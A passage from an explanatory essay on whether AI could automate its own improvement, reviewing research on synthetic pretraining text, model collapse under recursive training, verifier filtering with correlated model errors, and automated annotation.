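Even there, researchers need some way to tell that a new model is better. They can measure much of a model's programming ability in-house, but if they want a system that learns any job, they need evidence about jobs, and Reed's argument about other fields then applies to AI research too.

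### Disputed questions of fact

According to Transformer, the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Optimists think AI could begin transforming the world within months of automating its own improvement, while sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, twenty years or longer. Evidence can help resolve much of this disagreement.

- **Generated text.** How much can a model add to pretraining by rewriting what people have already written? Reed's argument leaves room for large gains in fields where the text is the work, and much smaller ones elsewhere.
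- **Repeated training.** Do models get worse when they learn from the output of earlier models, and how much human or observed data prevents it? Davidson needs the damage to stay manageable through many rounds.
- **Machine labels.** Can a model judge answers reliably when no proof, program or outcome settles them? If not, AI researchers working alone would lack trusted labels in most fields.
- **Training environments.** Can AI systems build useful environments without experts, and do the skills learned there transfer? Reed and Patel see mostly piecemeal gains so far.
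- **Benchmarks.** Can AI systems write tests that predict performance outside the laboratory? Goodhart's law does the most damage if they can't.
- **Observed data.** How many real examples does a system need to learn a new job, and how quickly can anyone collect them? Davidson expects months in cooperative industries, while Reed expects a long process of deployment.

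## How far generated text can replace collected text in pretraining

The question about generated text is the easiest of these disputed questions to test. A research group with a few dozen chips can have a model rewrite a collection of web pages, train a new model on the result and see whether it learns more than one trained on the original pages. Several groups have done this, mostly with small models.

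Researchers have measured two different benefits of generated text. Some assume an ample supply of web text and measure how much less training a model needs when they add generated text. Others fix the supply of human writing and measure how far generated text can stretch it. Training is often several times faster with generated text, but the savings in human writing are much smaller. Those savings matter more for whether developers can stop collecting text.

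### How a model makes training text

In rephrasing, a model called the generator rewrites an existing document according to an instruction. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used four instructions to build FinePhrase, an open dataset described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* The instructions were to turn each web page into a mathematics problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a step-by-step tutorial. An invented notice about a ferry shows what two of these instructions do.

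| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Source page | The island ferry leaves at 9:15 and takes 40 minutes. From November to March it runs on Saturdays only. |
| Mathematics problem | Mara takes the ferry and then walks 25 minutes to the lighthouse. When does she get there? The ferry arrives 40 minutes after 9:15, at 9:55. Adding 25 minutes gives 10:20. |
| Frequently asked question | Can I visit the island on a Tuesday in January? No, because in January the ferry runs only on Saturdays. |

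Neither version adds a fact about the ferry. Both work out something that the notice leaves its readers to infer.

Textbook-style generation relies much less on the source text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew keywords from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write short textbook chapters about them, often with exercises. The keywords supply only the topic, so the facts have to come from what the model learned in training.

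SynthLLM, the system in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025), generates questions by combining concepts from different documents. It uses classifiers to find good mathematics pages and extracts their main concepts. A graph algorithm picks combinations of concepts from several pages, a model writes a question that needs all of them, and a model then writes the answer. A page on compound interest and a page on probability might yield a question about the expected return on a risky loan. There are far more combinations of concepts than pages, so SynthLLM runs out of questions much later than a system that takes one page at a time.

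Another method teaches a model how documents relate to each other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, search a corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They train a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then give the model documents from the corpus, and it writes a new related document for each.

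The companions can differ greatly from the source. From one forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model generated a general essay on espresso machines and a promotional article about the city's cafés. The poster had complained that Café Lestat bought good beans but had average baristas, while the article called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of the generated documents when the generator was trained on 10 billion tokens, and in 8.7% when it was trained on 50 billion. The rate for real documents was 1.8%.

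Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, build documents longer than the originals in two ways. One is to join all the rewrites of a page end to end, where ordinary rephrasing would scatter them through the corpus. The other is to split the page into pieces and insert a short rationale at each split for how the next piece follows from what came before. Joined rewrites worked best with the original page at the end. Kim and colleagues suspect that models learn more from predicting a detailed page after a vaguer rewrite than from the reverse.

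### Faster training when web text is plentiful

Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone.

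That figure probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered. Developers normally discard most of the poor pages before training, which already provides some of the benefit of having a generator rewrite messy pages into clear prose.

The same caution applies to BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb's mix to match the result of training on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia, was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI rewrote pages that it had already selected for quality, so neither figure isolates the effect of rewriting.

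Niklaus and colleagues chose a harder baseline, a well-filtered web collection called DCLM. For each recipe they generated about 10.5 billion tokens, mixed them half and half with good web pages, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM alone scored 13.77. Adding generated mathematics problems raised the score to 15.31 and adding tables raised it to 14.83, but adding plain rewrites in the style of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.14. The instruction given to the generator mattered more than the generator's size. A generator with 27 billion parameters produced slightly less useful mathematics problems than one with 1 billion.

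Variety also mattered more than neatness. Two small generators, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, each wrote 1,000 mathematics problems. All of Qwen3's samples had a complete problem and solution, but 115 opened with identical text. Only 68% of SmolLM2's samples had a complete solution, yet models trained on its output did better. Someone judging the data from a few samples would probably have picked Qwen3.

Rewriting can also increase the supply of usable text without new collection by improving pages that developers would otherwise throw away. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages with the lowest ratings for educational quality and mixed them with good ones. A model trained on this mix scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for a model trained only on the good pages.

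The improvement was uneven. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from training on text that looks like benchmark questions. Millidge suspected the same of Qwen3.

### How much of the mix a model can write

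Generated text costs computation that the developer could have spent on more training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this cost when they look for the best mixture. They estimate the total computation as

6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*,

where *N* and *D* are again the new model's parameters and training tokens, *R* is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and *N*ᵣ is the number of parameters in the generator. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The generator needs about two to read each token of the source and two more to write each token of the rewrite.

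If a generator with 1.7 billion parameters writes 32% of the corpus, generation adds about 21% to the compute needed to train a model of the same size, but only 1.6% for a model with 22 billion parameters. Rewriting therefore adds proportionally less compute as the trained model grows. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at one about 3,000 times larger.

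They predicted the 32% share of rewrites from small runs, then tested it by training a model with 22 billion parameters. The model's error was within 1.1% of the forecast and lower than that of otherwise identical models trained on 0%, 50% or 100% rewrites. An earlier scaling study had projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The new model also predicted text better than its generator on 10 of 16 sources, though the generator was still slightly ahead on average. The generator's training had used about ten times as much computation. But the new model had 13 times as many parameters, and a version trained without any rewrites already beat the generator on six sources, so the result is weaker evidence of surpassing the generator than it seems.

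For mathematics and code, the best share of generated text rose to 100%. However, the web collection contained relatively little code, while the generator had trained on large code and mathematics datasets, and its rewrites contained some of that knowledge. A developer with access to those datasets could have trained on them directly. The result therefore doesn't show that generated code is better than collected code.

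Other researchers recommend quite different shares. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. The difference probably reflects what they measured. Models predict ordinary web text better when they have trained on a lot of it, whereas benchmark questions favour the structured forms that Niklaus and colleagues generated. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less generated text. This seems to contradict the rising share in the newer work, but the two trends aren't directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues held the training data at 50 billion tokens as the models grew and did not count the compute used for generation.

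None of these percentages measures how much collection a developer can skip. A corpus that is 80% rewrites still depends entirely on collected documents, because every rewrite starts from one.

### Stretching a fixed supply of human writing

A developer that runs short of text can also repeat it, so generated text is worth making only if it works better than repetition. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, while passes beyond about forty brought little further benefit.

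Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens of real web text and a model with 300 million parameters. They carefully tuned the number of repetitions so that they compared the generated text against a strong baseline. They estimated data efficiency, meaning how many times as much real text the model would have needed to do equally well without generated text. With 32 rewrites of every page, data efficiency was 1.48 for ordinary rephrasing, 1.64 for joined rewrites and 1.80 for inserted rationales.

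Generated text replaces much less than its own volume of collected text. The average page had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite 708, so 32 rewrites came to about 18 times as much text as the original, but they helped only as much as 48% more real data. The rationales were shorter, at 424 tokens on average, and about 11 times as much text as the original helped as much as 80% more real data. Gains from ordinary rephrasing had nearly stopped by the thirty-second rewrite, though gains from the long documents showed less sign of levelling off.

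The generator in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on far more text than the small model, so some of the benefit may come from what the generator had already learned. Kim and colleagues argue against this explanation because a student model five times as large benefited more, even though it was closer to the generator in ability.

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their generator learned only from the corpus it was extending. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters 10 billion tokens of real text and enough computation to train on 200 billion. Repeating the real text 20 times produced an average accuracy of 49.5% on question-answering benchmarks. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion generated tokens added 2.2 percentage points. Training on 200 billion tokens of real text instead added 5.1 points, so the generated text provided about 42% of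 the gain from 20 times as much real text.

In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion training tokens, generated text produced 49% of the possible gain in accuracy, but this was only 0.7 points out of 1.5. On held-out web text, it produced only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

Roberts and colleagues also trained generators on the same 5 billion tokens of real text as the models that would learn from their rewrites, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. To teach each generator to follow instructions, they showed it 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. At every size, a model trained on a mixture of real text and rewrites beat the best model trained on repeated real text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the training budget grew from three passes over the data to twenty-four, so generated text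 is much more valuable when real text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

But generating more text from a fixed set of documents eventually stops helping. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on up to 700 million tokens generated from one such set, accuracy levelled off with every existing method, even with a stronger generator. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes training the generator, with rewards for staying faithful to the source and for writing text that helps the particular model being trained on it.

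Qin and colleagues forecast a later plateau for SynthLLM's recombined mathematics questions, with gains diminishing after about 300 billion tokens. Their largest dataset had only 4.5 billion tokens, so the forecast extends the curve almost seventyfold. They also forecast that a model with 3 billion parameters would overtake one with 8 billion after a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. Because they further trained finished models in one subject, the 300-billion-token figure is a poor guide to how much general pretraining text a model could generate.

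### Why rewriting cannot supply a missing fact

Information theory sets a limit on all these methods, known as the data processing inequality. Let *F* be some fact about the world, *S* the source documents, *G* the generator and *W* the text it writes. If *W* depends only on *S*, *G* and random choices unconnected to *F*, then

*I*(*F*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *S*, *G*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated text can't reveal more about the fact than the source and the generator already did together.

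Suppose a developer wants to know how many passengers took the island ferry last winter. The notice does not give the number, and it was not in the generator's training data. The generator can still write "about 2,300 passengers", and may be right, but nobody could learn the true figure from that sentence. More rewrites of the notice would not help, so somebody has to count the passengers or find the ferry company's records.

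A model can gain from training on text from a generator that learned from the same documents. The inequality limits what the text contains, but a model learns only part of what its training text contains. Kim and colleagues compare rephrasing to training image models on blurred copies of photographs, a standard technique in computer vision. A blurred copy has less information than the original, but models learn more from both than from the original alone. A model may barely learn a fact stated once in an awkward sentence. Repeating the fact in a table, a worked problem and an answer to a question gives the model more chances to learn it and to connect it with others.

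The source documents seem to matter as well. Kim and colleagues also had a model generate text without a source document and trained a new model of the same kind on it. This improved a single model but no longer helped once they averaged the predictions of many models, whereas rephrasing still did.

How much the limit matters depends on the field. In mathematics, the axioms and definitions already imply the theorems, so a system that thinks for long enough can write down true results that no person has written. In programming, it can run the code to see what happens. For passenger numbers, crop yields or customers' choices, thinking harder about old documents doesn't help. This supports Reed's distinction between fields where the text is the work and fields where it only describes the work.

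The limit is also relevant to Davidson's paradigm tax. Once AI researchers' experiments have shown how a new technique behaves, the inequality doesn't prevent AI systems from using those results to write the missing tutorials.

### What developers disclose

Generated text is now common in pretraining, but developers rarely publish enough to show how much they depend on it. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it. Hugging Face, which made FinePhrase, says Nemotron 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Arcee Trinity were trained with synthetic data. Both lists are second-hand, and neither gives the share of each corpus that was generated.

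Published datasets and smaller developers offer more detail. Nvidia rephrased about two trillion tokens for its open Nemotron-CC dataset, according to Niklaus and colleagues. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that supplements human-written code with generated code reviews, explanations, question-answer pairs, and translations of programs from one language to another.

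### The labour and the computation

Most of the human work in these projects is thinking, and automated AI researchers could do it much faster. They could write hundreds of instructions for the generator, read thousands of outputs for repetition and errors, choose which pages to rewrite, and code the whole pipeline. The work also includes ordinary software engineering, such as DatologyAI's rebuild of its generation system, which it did partly because the old one was slow to iterate on.

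Better engineering also reduces the computation needed. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours, or roughly six days on 100 Nvidia H100 chips. With a small generator and faster decoding, they produced about 30 times as many tokens per chip-hour as REWIRE, an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator. At FinePhrase's speed, the trillion-token corpus imagined at the start would take about 30,000 chip-hours.

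Finding the recipe took much more computation than using it. Hugging Face says the project ran 90 experiments, generated over a trillion tokens and used 12.7 years of chip time, more than seven times what the final dataset needed. Individual steps varied greatly in how much computation they used.

| Job | Chip time | Time on 1,000 chips, if the work divides perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Generate text for one FinePhrase experiment, cheapest recipe | 8 days | 12 minutes |
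| The same, most expensive recipe | Over 15 months | About 11 hours |
| Generate the final FinePhrase dataset | 612 days | 15 hours |
| Train one of Yang and colleagues' models on 200 billion tokens | 11,000 hours | 11 hours |
| Train one on a trillion tokens | 59,000 hours | 2.5 days |

Small tests can finish within hours. Niklaus and colleagues trained each test model on 64 chips, which would take less than two hours if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second. Generating the text with the recipe that needs the least compute would take the same chips another three hours. Ten rounds, each depending on the last, could therefore finish in about two days if the thinking between rounds took no time. Ten rounds of the trillion-token test would take almost 25 days on 1,000 chips, not counting the time to generate the text.

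AI researchers would therefore want to rely on small tests, but they could reject a good recipe if a test ends before the benefit appears. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues' generated documents also made their model worse at first, and helped only once the model trained on repeated text had stopped improving.

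Forecasting can sometimes let a developer skip the expensive full-scale test. The 22-billion-parameter run used 33 times as much computation as the largest run Roberts and colleagues used to predict its result. But they first had to train many smaller models, at eleven different shares of rewritten text, and their forecast applies to one web collection, one generator and four styles of rewriting. AI researchers who invent a new recipe would have to train another set of models before they could forecast its performance at full scale.

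## Whether training on generated data degrades later models

Most of the experiments on rephrased text covered a single round, in which one model wrote the text and another learned from it. During a takeoff, the process would repeat, because each new model would help write the training data for its successor. Even a small loss of quality and diversity in each round could add up to a large one over many rounds, a problem researchers call model collapse.

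### How repeated copying loses variety

In the simplest example, the model is a normal distribution (the bell curve) rather than a neural network. It has only two parameters, its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A researcher draws *n* real measurements, fits a curve to them and discards the measurements. She then draws *n* new values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats.

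Suppose she uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the curve under which her sample is most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the sample from the sample's own mean. That mean always fits the sample at least as well as the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average, by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. After *k* rounds the expected variance is

σ² × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*k*,

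where σ² is the original variance. With *n* = 100, each round costs only 1%, but after 100 rounds about 37% of the variance remains.

A few runs that keep unusually high variance pull up that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant, but a typical run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds and eventually approaches zero. It shrinks because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the starting amount.

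Degradation affects rare events first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, a value three of the original standard deviations from the mean goes from appearing about once in 370 draws to about once in 1.4 million.

Something similar happens with separate categories, such as words or types of software bug. If a category has a probability of one in a million, a sample of a million items has a 37% chance of not containing it. In that case, a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly gives the category a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it.

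This kind of loss is slow when each round uses many samples. With *n* samples per round, the bell curve takes roughly *n* rounds to lose most of its variance, so with a million samples it would take about a million rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) concludes from similar simple cases that language models might take very many rounds to forget fairly common words and phrases.

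### The origin of the alarm

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known warning. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The paper attributes both to three sources of error that compound over generations of models: samples are finite, models may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit.

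"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. For each passage of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, and the next generation trained on that output. The model trained on the real text had a perplexity of 34, where lower means better at predicting real text. Later generations that trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

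The set-up was harsh. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so every round removed variety by design as well as by accident. The set-up also discarded the human text after training one model, which developers don't normally do. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports the criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios in this literature rest on unrealistic training set-ups.

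### Replacing data and accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old training data with keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Error on the original stories rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to the existing data.

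Accumulation produces larger datasets, which could have explained part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by giving each generation an equally large dataset made only of generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* inputs by giving each input a weight. Each round has *T* examples, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

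σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

If new labels replace old ones, generation *n* has *n* times this error. If the data accumulates, the multiplier is only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The newest batch makes up one part in *n* of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the model one *n*th as far, and squaring that distance gives 1/*n*².

| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations, as a multiple of the first model's | After 100 |
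|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch, always the same size | 10 | 100 |
| Latest generated batch, larger each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All real and generated data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has hardly grown since the tenth.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs vary equally and independently, and that *T* is at least *d* + 2. Every round also reuses the same correct inputs and generates only the labels. Most importantly, the errors are random, so they partly cancel out. A language model, by contrast, writes the questions as well as the answers and can make the same mistake every time.

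The image experiments were less reassuring than the proof. With a simple generator of human faces, error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses and accessories.

### A fixed training budget and a small generated share

Accumulation makes every dataset larger than the last, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep training on all the data for long. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a version that needs less compute, in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five test settings, two of them using language models, error grew faster than with full accumulation but slower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

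For the bell curve with full accumulation, they worked out where the process ends. The expected variance approaches

σ² × sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*).

With 100 samples per round, that is 98.4% of the original, however many rounds follow.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that both the number of real examples and their share of the mix matter. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small model from Google, on mixtures of real examples and the model's own output. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand generated ones helped. With more than that, generated examples almost always hurt, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. The generated examples were almost unfiltered, which may explain why they did so much worse than the rewritten web pages in pretraining.

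A more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They prove, again for regression, that one generated example in a thousand can be enough to stop larger datasets from improving a model. In a simple version, the error is roughly

σ²*d*/*m* + *p*²*c*²,

where *m* is the number of examples, *p* is the generated share, and *c*² is the extra error of a model trained only on generated data. More examples shrink the first term but not the second.

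However, the second term is only a millionth of *c*² when *p* is one in a thousand. If *d* is 10 and both σ² and *c*² are 1, it becomes the larger term only after ten million examples, compared with a thousand when the generated share is 10%. The result also assumes that generated data stays equally flawed and that the developer mixes it in without selection. A better generator lowers *c* and therefore the limit.

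### Why the findings seem to conflict

These studies gave their models different data and used the word "collapse" for different things.

| Study | Data for each new model | What counts as collapse | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Previous model's output, with or without 10% of the original | Losing rare content, then most variety | Clear damage without original data, minor damage with it |
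| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Everything so far | Error that keeps growing | Avoided in regression and language models |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Fixed-size sample of everything so far | A model that becomes useless | Gradual damage that usually levels off |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Real data plus a fixed share of worse data | More data no longer helps | Possible even at one part in a thousand |

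A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the regression with *d* = 10, *T* = 111 and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds of accumulation the error is about 0.16, which counts as avoiding collapse. If all 11,100 examples had been real, the error would have been about 0.0009. The model has therefore collapsed badly by the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which is error far above what the same amount of natural data would give.

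Keeping old data therefore protects a developer's models against getting worse. But a takeoff requires models to improve, and keeping old data doesn't make unfiltered model output a substitute for new data.

Other recent theory adds conditions to the hopeful results. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the dataset grows. It studies whether generated labels can lead an automatic filter to drop an important input before the final model sees it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) considers image-style generators that receive a fixed share of fresh real data every round. Stopping a process early when the mathematics assumes it will finish is enough to make these models drift away from the real data, and larger samples would not correct that kind of error.

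*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) examines what happens when several developers' models learn from a shared pool of generated text. A model could pick up knowledge from another developer's private data this way, but the models also became more alike. The paper's review of published training data for Llama, GPT and Phi suggests that developers reuse old data and add new material, as Kazdan and colleagues assumed.

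### What a verifier adds

Developers also rarely train on everything a model writes. They use a verifier to discard bad items. Suppose a share *g* of the items is good, and the verifier passes a share *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones. The share of kept items that are good is

*ga*/(*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

If 60% of the items are good and the verifier passes 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, it keeps 54 good items and four bad ones out of every 100, so about 93% of the kept items are good. If the verifier passes half of the bad items, it keeps 20 of them, and only 73% of the kept items are good.

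*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, a verifier filters it and the model retrains on what is left. In linear regression, the model moves towards the verifier's estimate of the true parameters. It therefore converges on the truth if the verifier is right on average, but may improve at first and then get worse if the verifier is slightly wrong.

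Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the model's estimate starts at 9.8. Each round closes 30% of the gap between the two estimates. The model's estimate is 10.01 after one round and 10.16 after two. It keeps moving towards 10.5, where its error would be 0.5, compared with 0.2 at the start.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains in practice too. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. Retraining without this filter badly degraded the images. The filtered generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the best verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so the improvement came indirectly from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer real images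 produced smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline.

Filtering can also cause the narrowing it is meant to prevent. The digit verifier tended to reject kinds of images that were harder for the generator to make. Suppose unusual items make up 5% of the good ones, and a verifier passes half of them but 92% of the rest. Its overall pass rate for good items is still about 90%. If each new model reproduces the mix it trained on, unusual items fall to about one in 8,500 good ones after ten rounds.

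### Mistakes that generator and verifier share

The filtering formula's accuracy depends on its estimate of *b*, the share of bad items that get through. A developer might measure *b* at 10% on ordinary mistakes, but the generator's own mistakes may be much harder for the verifier to catch because both models learned from similar text. If both learned that every fourth year is a leap year, without the exception for most century years, the verifier will approve a calculation that gives February 1900 a 29th day.

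In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 items are good. Suppose 15 of the 40 bad items come from misconceptions that the verifier shares, so it passes all 15, along with 10% of the other 25. About 76% of the kept items are then good, compared with the 93% the developer expected. The developer would expect a second verifier with the same pass rates and independent errors to raise the share to 99%. If the second verifier has the same misconceptions as the first, the share stays at about 76%.

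Repeated training makes this worse. The verifier passes every shared mistake but only 90% of good items, so the proportion of shared mistakes grows with each round. If every new model reproduces the mix it trained on, only 58% of the kept items are good after ten rounds, less than before any filtering.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key for others inflated the scores of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct.

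Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they supply about as much independent evidence as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judgements from small open models, with ρ at 0.21, were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong answer key.

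Using a different kind of verifier doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and finds that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Running a program or checking a formal proof is a better safeguard because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment. These checks can still miss errors that the tests or the formal statement don't cover.

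### Many generations with little new human data

During a takeoff, a company could keep using the human data it already had, and it would know which text its own models had written. Recognising AI-generated text on the open web is harder, so pages collected before such text became common may grow more valuable.

Automation would mainly change how many model generations are trained per unit of human data. If a company trains a new generation every two weeks instead of every six months, and people keep writing at the same rate, each generation has about a thirteenth as much new human text. The effect on later models depends on whether the errors in the generated data are random.

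Consider linear regression again, with large, balanced datasets. Every generation trains on the same real examples, which make up a share *r* of its data, and fills the rest with fresh output from the previous model. If the errors are purely random, the expected error settles at

1 + (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

times that of a model trained on the real examples alone. This never exceeds 1.5, even if *r* is tiny, because the real examples keep pulling each new model back. A thousand generations would do little more damage than a few dozen at *r* = 10%.

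Systematic errors behave differently because they push the model in the same direction every round. If each push is the same size, the total displacement settles at (1 − *r*)/*r* times one push, where *r* is the share of real data. That is nine times with 10% real data and 99 times with 1%. At 10%, the model gets halfway to that limit in about seven rounds, which would take three and a half years with a round every six months but only 14 weeks with one every two weeks. Automated researchers working at the faster pace would have to notice the drift much sooner, and they might share the misconception that causes it.

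Davidson's explosion is therefore fairly safe from the original form of model collapse, at least while the company keeps its human data. The greater danger is that models become better than their verifiers. A verifier that is better than the model improves it, but the calculation by Yi and colleagues implies that the same verifier would eventually make a model worse if that model were better than the verifier. In programming and mathematics, tests and proofs can keep supplying information as models improve. Elsewhere, AI researchers could give the verifier more time to think than the generator had, but extra thinking doesn't reliably remove a misconception that both models learned from the same source.

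Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. If experts check 400 of the kept items and find about three-quarters good, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points. At ten minutes an item, the check takes about 67 hours of work, which 20 experts could finish in half a day. They could repeat the check for every generation, provided they can still recognise a good answer and don't have to wait months to learn whether it was right.

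## Labels made by models instead of people

Twenty experts can check 400 items in half a day, but a dataset may have a million. Crowd workers and research assistants used to label most of the rest. In automated annotation, a language model labels these items instead and people check only a small part of its work, which could save most of the human hours. However, it is hard to know whether the labels are right when no program or proof can verify them.

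### How automated annotation works

Suppose a company has a million conversations in which an AI assistant helped someone with a software problem, and wants to know which ones ended with the problem solved. It writes a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases, such as when a user finds a workaround or stops replying. People label a small random sample to find gaps in the rules. The company then revises the codebook and has several models apply it to every conversation.

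The models will disagree about some conversations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends sending those to people, because models tend to disagree about the same texts that divide careful human coders.

This check misses any mistake that all the models make. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored errors that the judges shared. People therefore also need to review a random sample of items, including ones the models agree on.

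*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a small human-labelled sample to find which of a model's labels needed rechecking. The model judged whether generated medical texts revealed a sensitive diagnosis, and a person who could not see its verdicts labelled a random sample of 300. In that sample, the model missed no diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of the 19, it had inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone. An annotator then reviewed all 1,084 positive labels on generated texts where the model had relied only on symptoms, and reversed 82% of them.

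### Where models agree with people

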